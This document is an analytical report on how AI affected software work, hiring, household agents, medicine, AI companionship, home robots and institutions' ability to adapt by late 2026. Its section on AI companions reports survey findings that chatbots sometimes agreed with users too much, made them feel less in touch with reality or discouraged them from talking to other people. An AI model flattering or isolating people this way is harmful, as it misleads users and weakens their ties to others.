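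Reviewing code now takes up much of the time that typing it used to. An engineer at Anthropic told the company's researchers that the job had become at least 70 per cent reviewing and revising code, according to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*. Schwartz's *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* includes a gloomier account, in which it is tiring to spend all day reading code one didn't write and boring to mind an agent. The burden may ease, since Manrubia finds he has to correct small details less and less as the models improve.

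It is harder to say whether programmers work longer hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research at one American technology company, where staff took on more tasks and worked more hours after adopting AI, and some prompted it over lunch. It also cites data on more than 500 developers, who merged 27.2 per cent more pull requests and made 19.6 per cent more commits outside their usual hours. If total commits grew as much as pull requests, though, a slightly smaller share of them came outside usual hours than before.

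*AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to developers. In the survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI let them deliver more without working longer. But only a quarter said it saved them ten hours a week or more, down from 68 per cent the year before, although the tools had improved. Reviewing may have taken up the time saved. People may also have forgotten how long the work used to take, which would be the habituation that Altman describes.

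For programmers like Wellons, AI arrived much as Aschenbrenner expected, like a colleague who suddenly took over the main task. People who blog about their AI tools aren't typical, but they are more than a tiny fringe. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, use it for an average of 20 hours a week.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its developers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April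 2026.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, the researchers would attribute the difference between 24 and 30 to AI, a gain of 25 per cent.

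By this measure, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use, to about one and a half times its old level. He and colleagues also followed developers month by month and found that output had doubled after about nine months. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. It is therefore much clearer that AI raises output than by how much.

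The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to hit a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, though activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent of the total.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measure could miss slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

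Most of the burden fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Because the total had also grown, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review by April 2026 as before.

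The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. This result favours the view that people hand over decisions without noticing. But AI may not be the whole cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers whose projects had adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did reviews in projects without agents.

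The gain built up slowly, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to need time to learn what a tool is good for. The company's older code also resembles David's old factories, since AI raised output on it by only about 12 per cent, which could be chance, compared with 44 per cent in newer projects. But nine months is very short compared with the forty years that factories took to get half their power from electric motors. The company is a best case according to He and colleagues, because it had many new projects and set no limit on AI spending. By April 2026, it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about twenty times as much as in the previous July.

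### From code to finished software

A pull request has to go through further steps before it becomes software that people use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers across several stages of production and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while a developer watches, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many supposed non-users were probably using AI privately.

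| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A simple illustration shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which writing code takes 36, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the release now takes

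64 + 36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 76.9 hours

and the team can make 100 ÷ 76.9 ≈ 1.3 times as many releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, a release would still take 64 hours, and the number of releases would rise by only 56 per cent.

The 36 per cent is the value needed to make the calculation work, not something Demirer and colleagues measured. It is close to an independent estimate by Dubach (2026) that writing code makes up 25 to 35 per cent of the work of making software.

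Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort such as reviewing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people put in the same effort, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so p is −3 and the output is a very poor substitute for human effort. If θ is a half, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount. Making AI write code still faster would therefore add almost nothing to that stage's output until reviewing changed.

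The count of releases may understate what AI achieved, because a release with twice as many new features still counts as one. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues also found that, although more new apps have appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025, their total use in the first three months after launch has not risen. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

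*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 firms, supports the finding that much of the gain disappears before the software is finished. After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30 per cent more code, but the number of tasks or projects they completed showed no statistically significant rise. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49 per cent, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The company that doubled its output had largely avoided this delay by letting AI review the code.

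These two results support Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of office work to a sandwich, in which AI compresses only the middle layer. But the same arithmetic allows for a later jump in output. If the team in the illustration came to trust AI with all but 10 of the 100 hours, and AI did its part almost instantly, the team could make ten times as many releases. People who expect AI to arrive suddenly as a remote colleague can therefore accept the 30 per cent figure and still expect a much larger change once people stop checking AI's work.

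### Feeling faster and being faster

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. People often cited this result as proof that AI coding tools didn't work. It is now out of date, because the developers used tools that predate the improvements of late 2025.

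METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. This time, ten of the original developers spent 18 per cent less time on tasks when they used AI, and 47 new developers spent 4 per cent less. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no saving.

The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without it, so the study missed some of the tasks where AI saves the most time.

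The developers' reluctance is some evidence that people find it hard to take work back once they have handed it over. But people also refuse to give up tools simply because they are convenient, such as washing machines, and the developers still knew how to do the tasks themselves.

The first trial is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people use AI for optional tasks that add little value. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of three days, although her project hardly needed one. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so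 a high share of enthusiasts among them may also have raised the average.

### The whole economy

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

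Even a large change in programming would be hard to see in national growth figures. Suppose programmers produce 2 per cent of the country's output and AI raises their output by 30 per cent. National output would rise by 0.6 per cent, but only once. Spread over two years, that would add 0.3 percentage points to growth each year, which would be easy to miss among the usual ups and downs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect weak productivity growth, but it is only weak evidence for their view over the others. Aschenbrenner's supporters can say that the jump hasn't come yet, and Kokotajlo can say that the best models are still inside the laboratories. Altman never expected a sudden break. People could also hand over many small decisions to AI without producing much more. The figure is mainly evidence against the view that the AI of 2025 would transform the economy within a year.

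The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment in AI. But building data centres is different from using AI to do more work. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that the building has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imports. A $100 million data centre that uses $70 million of foreign equipment directly adds only $30 million to GDP. Furman thinks the signs that AI has made work more productive are small and open to dispute. Electricians, who help build the data centres, may therefore notice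 the AI boom well before accountants do, whichever of the five views is right.

The change in workers' share of income looks more dramatic. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income from everything the country produces. The share is on course to be below half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026).

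Kulveit and colleagues expect workers' share of income to fall even while pay rises. But a profitable boom in building AI infrastructure can also lower that share without AI replacing anyone, because companies that sell chips and computing power may earn a great deal from it. The fall would be better evidence for their view if it continued after the boom ended, or if it was largest in the industries that use AI most.

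### Who gets hired

The most detailed new evidence on hiring comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which examined the company's records. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning said AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did one in five in software engineering.

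Anthropic was growing very fast, so a smaller share of juniors among its technical hires does not have to mean fewer juniors. The number fell only if technical hiring less than tripled, since 9 per cent of a tripled total equals 27 per cent of the original. Some caution is also needed because Anthropic sells the product that its managers say is replacing new hires.

At Anthropic, people's attention has become the scarce resource. By August, the agents staff directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include the waiting, they contain only about 1.2 hours of work. Even staff outside the technical departments would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. One engineer described "an army of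 Claudes", all asking for attention. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits, while the typical employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which suggests that much of the extra code did not lead to better models, just as much of the extra code elsewhere did not lead to releases.

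A shortage of attention could explain why managers prefer experienced people. Junior programmers and AI agents both need supervision, but an agent is cheaper and can start today. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly look for independence and judgement, and put less weight on technical knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) suggests that the need for people will either slow the gains from AI or keep everyone employed. For now, it seems to be slowing the gains somewhat and keeping some people employed, mainly those who already have judgement.

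Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's study of the wider economy in early 2026 found few signs of lost jobs, but some early signs that young people were finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, according to AI Directory's *Anthropic report finds AI job impacts are limited so far*. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but for engineers alone they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent. If a firm with 100 engineers stopped hiring its usual five juniors a year and shrank to 95 engineers, that would be consistent with their result.

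Hiring fewer juniors could also create a shortage of reviewers later, because people learn to judge code partly by writing it. In an Anthropic experiment that Scientific American describes, programmers who used AI to work with unfamiliar software were not significantly faster, and scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Those who asked the AI to explain things generally did better than those who only had it write the code. Juniors may learn less from their colleagues too. One engineer, who was sad to need other people less, told Anthropic that junior staff came to ask questions less often.

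Several views can explain the fall in junior hiring. Firms that take on AI as a remote colleague would probably stop hiring before they dismissed anyone, but firms that reorganise slowly might do the same. If laboratories have AI first, the change would show up early at Anthropic, because its staff use models that nobody else has. If that is the main reason, junior hiring should fall at ordinary software firms within months of their getting models as good as Anthropic's current ones. If the fall takes many years, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will be the better one.

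## What changes at home, in medicine and in friendships

Families don't record what they do the way programmers record every change to their code, so evidence about private life comes mostly from surveys, companies' user figures and journalists' product tests. People have imagined private life with artificial general intelligence in far more detail than anyone has measured how AI is changing it. Some of what they imagined can now be compared with what households could do in late 2026.

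### What people expected

The boldest hopes are for medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicts that "powerful AI", roughly his term for AGI, will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years' progress in five to ten years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists the advances Amodei has in mind, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

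Part of Amodei's case is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often several each. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, and if so, AI could supply much more skill. The argument is good, but successful researchers also get better laboratories and more money, which would help them succeed again whatever their talent. Amodei is, however, "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, in a passage that Lockwood quotes with approval.

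In late 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) asked 328 technology experts about life in 2040. More than half expected AI to do more good than harm in healthcare, shopping and everyday work tasks, but most were more worried than hopeful about people's relationships with one another.

A second group of more than 300 experts answered questions about 2035. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* reports that 61 per cent expected deep or revolutionary change in how people think, feel and behave. The group expected AI to harm nine of twelve human traits, including empathy, mental well-being and the sense of purpose, and to help curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Half thought the good and bad effects would roughly balance overall. Neither group was a random sample, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

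In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, offered $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of 2045. Entrants had to write a timeline and two short stories about a day in someone's life. Entries included "digital nations" that replace today's countries and AI that lets people talk to animals, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

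The stories are better evidence of what people would like than of what they expect. The rules of the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* called for worlds in which AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. One entrant called his own story "extremely contrived" on the institute's podcast, because he thought AGI that came so fast would almost certainly go badly.

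### A day with one agent

*Humans can shift their focus from deepening their intelligence* (Yasmeen, 2025), one of the more cheerful essays in the 2035 collection, describes a world in which AI assistants do 75 per cent of everyone's personal administration and save each person six hours of digital chores a day. If six hours is three-quarters of the total, people without help would have eight hours of these chores every day, which hardly anyone does. Much of the time people spend on screens is also leisure, which they wouldn't want to delegate. A saving of half an hour a day seems more realistic, and would still give people about 180 hours a year.

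Companies began selling agents for this kind of work in 2026. OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its owner closes ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that Dots stumbled a few times in the live demonstration. When a Dot has nothing to do, it looks through its owner's connected apps for ways to help, but in this mode it can only read, so it can't send messages or change files.

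Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* gives a typical example. When its owner asks about dinner, a Dot fills baskets at several delivery services, estimates tax and tip, and sends her a comparison to choose from. It may also notice that she has forgotten to send an invoice, prepare it and ask for her approval.

A reporter for a Brazilian magazine used a Dot for a week in *Uma semana com os dots* (Exame, 2026). It sorted the reporter's inbox, leaving the reporter only to press the button to delete everything. It also built a calendar of company results from chat messages, without anyone writing code, but the reporter still had to check the dates and times. The reporter found it irritatingly slow when an answer was needed at once. The magazine concluded that a Dot is worth having for anyone who can afford it.

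The table follows a hospital cook with two children through an imagined day on which one agent handles her forms, bookings and purchases.

| Time | What the agent does for her | Could an agent do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 | Sorts the night's email and deletes the junk | Yes, though she would be wise to press the delete button herself |
| 8.15 | Fills in a form for a school trip | Yes, but she should check what it says about allergies |
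| 11.00 | Moves a dental appointment to fit her new shifts | Probably, if the dentist takes bookings online |
| 16.00 | Spots that the electricity company has billed her twice, and pays once | Not reliably |
| 17.30 | Orders dinner | It can fill the basket, and she picks the meal |
| 23.00 | Renews the car insurance she had forgotten about | It can notice, but it needs her permission to do anything |

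Agents are less reliable with bills. In the test with realistic inboxes, they often recommended duplicate or incorrect payments, so she may let one manage her inbox years before she gives it access to her bank account.

Even so, a reporter's willingness to pay for an agent that tidies an inbox comes close to meeting Narayanan's condition for "a big shift", which is a general assistant that he would want to use for emails and flights. However, booking a flight to the wrong city is harder to undo than a mistake in an inbox.

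### How many people use AI, and for what

Very few people have experienced even this much of the imagined day. On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in seven people alive. But IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that only about 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, the products built for longer tasks.

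Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Adding the two totals would double-count the many people who use both apps. Someone who opened Gemini once in a month also counts the same as someone who talks to it all day.

The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever* reports that 63 per cent of Gemini's users speak to it, and that a fifth of interactions in its live conversation mode involve a camera or a shared screen. For example, someone might point a phone at a leaking tap and ask which part to buy. The app also generates more than 150 million images a day, or about one a week for each user.

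At home, people mostly use AI to ask questions, show it things and make pictures. Altman's remark about an immense gap between what models can do and what people do with them therefore applies here too. Someone who has used ChatGPT every week since 2023 may believe she knows what AI can do without ever having seen it fill in a form.

### Medicine that patients don't notice

The best evidence about medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where patients had nothing to learn or install. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read some of the women's scans in the usual way, and radiologists working with AI read the rest. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no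 more false alarms.

This is an important gain, but hardly any individual could notice it. Suppose seven in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer that either the scan or later symptoms reveal. Finding another 6.7 per cent of those cancers would mean an earlier diagnosis for about one in 2,100 women screened. Her appointment, the machine and the kind of letter she gets would be the same as before, so she would probably never know if AI had saved her life.

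The trial's results do not yet show how many lives it saved. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm. The clearest benefit so far is to staff, since earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to ecancer (January 2026).

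The AI in the trial is also narrow. It only reads mammograms, so it would not meet any definition of AGI. Medicine could therefore improve without general AI, and patients who benefit will learn little about whether general AI exists.

New drugs take longer to reach patients. On 9 September 2026 the first patient received rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs, in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing before approval. Insilico Medicine calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. AI can speed up the search for a molecule, but researchers still have to wait to see whether it slows the decline in patients' lungs.

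Amodei has an answer to this. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell whether they work at all. A standard rule of thumb shows what he means. To compare the share of patients who recover with and without a drug, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

patients, where p is the average recovery rate in the two groups and d is the difference between them. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 per cent, each group needs about 1,600 people. If it raises recovery from 50 to 80 per cent, 40 are enough.

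Trials of more effective drugs would need far fewer volunteers, and doctors could finish recruiting them in weeks. But the trials themselves would not always be shorter. Testing whether a pill prevents dementia for ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts who will fall ill. A trial of 80 people is also too small to reveal rare side effects.

Patients would experience Amodei's compressed century only after this delay. Suppose AI speeds up discovery tenfold from 2030, so that researchers do 50 years' work by 2035, and that each discovery takes eight years to reach a hospital. A patient would read about many discoveries but notice nothing unusual in her treatment until 2038. For the next five years, she would see ten years' worth of new treatments every year.

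This assumes hospitals could test ten times as many treatments at once. If they could test only twice as many, the same 50 years' worth of progress would take 25 years, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Even if Amodei is entirely right about the laboratories, patients could see much slower progress. Even the three or four years that rentosertib needs are a long wait for someone whose lungs are already scarred.

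### People who confide in AI

AI has moved faster in friendships than in medicine because chatbots don't need approval before people can confide in them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found in May 2026 that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had recently used a chatbot for a social or emotional purpose. More than a third of those under 50 had done so, about twice the share among older people.

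The headline figure overstates how many people confide in AI. The centre counted amusement as one of the purposes, so someone who only asked for a funny poem would be a "companion user". It asked only these users its more detailed questions, so multiplying their answers by 27 per cent gives a rough idea of how common each experience is among all American adults online.

| Answer | Companion users | All online adults, roughly |
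|---|---|---|
| Have told AI things they wouldn't tell other people | 39% | 11% |
| Consider their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss these conversations a lot | 24% | 6% |
| Have used AI when feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Would rather talk to AI than to friends or family | 11% | 3% |
| Have used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

In *AI 2027*, one American in ten considers an AI a close friend by the summer of 2027. The share who considered an AI a friend was 8 per cent more than a year before that date, which is close to the prediction, although a friend isn't necessarily a close friend. This is one of the few predictions about the public in that story that already looks reasonable.

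AI companionship arrived without AGI. A companion has to be patient, pleasant and available at three in the morning, which is much easier than doing a bookkeeper's job. Many people may therefore feel that AI has arrived in their private lives long before it can do their work. Jaime Banks, who studies how people interact with machines at Syracuse University, told Newsday that some people mention conversations with AI companions the way they would mention taking the dog to the park.

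Teenagers seem to use AI for companionship more than adults do. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers, over 70 per cent had tried AI companions and half used them regularly, according to The Express Tribune. About a third used AI for social interaction or relationships, and 31 per cent found talking to AI at least as satisfying as talking to people.

The effects of AI companions are much less certain than the number of people who use them. About three-quarters of the adult companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and about one in six said they felt worse. Some also said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much (35 per cent), made them feel less in touch with reality (15 per cent) or discouraged them from talking to other people (6 per cent).

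These answers can't show how AI affected anyone. A man who feels better after an hour with a chatbot might otherwise have called his brother and felt better still. Lonely people may also be more likely to turn to AI, which would make it look as if AI caused their loneliness. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to choose at random who gets an AI companion, wait some months and then compare how often people with and without one see their friends.

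Excessive agreement is the most plausible harm, because it is also part of the appeal. Ganesh Nair, who is 18, said in The Express Tribune, "When you’re talking to AI, you are always right." An AI friend that always agrees with him can't tell him when he has behaved badly. But 39 per cent of the teenagers thought AI had helped them with social skills they could use in real life. Henning Schulzrinne, one of Elon University's experts, hoped for this and compared social bots to training wheels, though the comparison holds only if people eventually stop relying on the bots.

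AI may also change friendships between people. In Yasmeen's scenario for 2035, assistants send "heartfelt, automated messages to loved ones". She counts this as a convenience, but it is convenient only for the sender. A grandmother values a birthday message partly because her grandson remembered, and if she learns that his assistant sent it, she may start to doubt the messages he writes himself. Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, expected in the same collection that people would want proof that they were dealing with a human.

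### What a household robot can do

An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 2040 collection predicts robots that do whatever people don't want to do. In late 2026 an American household could order NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body covered by a knitted suit.

NEO still needs a good deal of human help. When *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot in 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Even then, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. At that speed, folding a basket of 30 items would take an hour. NEO was still some way from passing the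 coffee test.

The hardware has improved since then. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but adds that the robot still can't reliably work alone. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners will get a robot that does only basic chores by itself, and 1X has initially blocked cooking completely.

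For anything harder, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot through its cameras. The company blurs people and lets owners put rooms off limits, but the robot can't enter those rooms, so a family that wants privacy in the bathroom, for example, has to clean it themselves. Each session also provides training data for the robot's AI, which is a large part of why 1X wants to be in people's homes.

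Karpathy warned that automation may hide people doing the work elsewhere, and 1X is at least open about this. But NEO is hard to justify buying for now. If a cleaner charges $30 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee would pay for more than 16 hours of cleaning, including the bathroom.

### Who gets it last

Price explains much of the order in which people get access. Early in 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Dots were at first available only to paying customers in selected countries. British users had to wait about two months, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*. Nobody outside the United States will get a NEO before 2027.

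Free products don't reach everyone equally either. Among the American companion users, 44 per cent of those in households earning above $100,000 used AI every day, compared with 28 per cent of those in households earning below $50,000. People aged 45 and over were also much less likely than younger people to use it daily. The survey doesn't explain the gap between income groups, but people who work at a computer have more opportunity to practise than people who do manual work.

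Yasmeen is optimistic, but she expects many poorer countries to have gained less by 2035 because of lower literacy, higher unemployment and weaker infrastructure. In medicine, for example, AI that reads mammograms does nothing for a woman whose district has no mammography machine. A chatbot might help her more than it would help someone in Sweden, since it may be the nearest thing to a doctor she can consult. But she could get good advice for years before any nearby clinic offered the recommended treatment.

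People in rich countries may also wait a long time for physical help. An old man who can't wash or dress himself could have an agent that handles his pension and a chatbot that can recall all his stories. The humanoid robot NEO can lift about 70 kilograms, so it may already be strong enough to help him out of bed, but it would be unwise to let it try while it can't close a dishwasher without losing its balance.

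## Do schools, companies and governments get time to adapt?

A family can decide over dinner whether a chatbot may help with homework, but a school district needs a draft policy, public meetings and often a vote, and a parliament usually takes longer still. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this slowness could become dangerous. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Institutions would then have about a tenth of the usual time for each decision.

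### The Cuban Missile Crisis in 31 hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

Their best example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, after American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent 13 days looking for a way out. Most of them first favoured bombing the missile sites, but they settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually withdrew the missiles. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted

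13 × 24 ÷ 10 ≈ 31 hours

If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded much faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

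Faster technological change would leave people less time to adapt, because their thinking wouldn't speed up with it and many institutions have fixed schedules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In a world changing ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring five months' worth of change, and a president's four-year term would bring 40 years' worth.

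Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests that institutions may have time to adapt. If slow institutions also slow down the technology, a hospital that takes fifteen years to adopt AI has fifteen years to adapt. This objection is persuasive where an institution decides for itself whether to adopt AI, but weak where somebody else decides, as in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy could not make the Soviet Union build its missile sites more slowly.

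### Using AI to decide faster

Institutions can also use AI. It could read a drug trial's data in an hour, or check a draft law against every existing one overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such help could be very valuable, and that it makes sense to leave some problems until better AI exists. For example, spending years searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster.

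They also argue that AI advice might come too late or make little difference. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone had AI good enough to help prevent it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some are possible only before the outcome is known. America and China might agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because neither knows who will build it first, but the winner would have little reason to share afterwards.

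Officials also have to have access to the advice and be willing to take it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best models available to the public. Politicians choose human advisers partly for their loyalty, so a politician who ignores unwelcome advice from economists might also ignore it from an AI.

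Faster analysis would not shorten legal waiting periods either. Even if AI had read all of Pfizer's data in an hour, the regulator would still have had to give 15 days' notice. A government could shorten such periods, but they exist partly to let outsiders prepare objections, and outsiders would then have less time to do so.

### The school bans of September 2026

The two largest US school districts restricted ChatGPT within weeks of its launch in November 2022. Los Angeles banned it that December, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). But by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was also considering looser rules.

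In March 2026 New York City's school district proposed leaving most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the district shelved the draft, and a new chancellor admitted it had "missed the mark". On 2 September the city announced a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Some high schools will try a few AI tools under a teacher's supervision, and no student may use companion chatbots, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). The same day, it emerged that Los Angeles had blocked generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

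The districts had almost four years to adapt, but their rules still looked hurried. New York published its policy eight days before term, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but had not said which, and admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using. Los Angeles acted faster, partly because senior administrators imposed the ban on their own authority, without the elected board members whose job it was to decide. The board members found out in a committee meeting. Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026) reports that one of them, Kelly Gonez, had thought the previous year's rules still applied.

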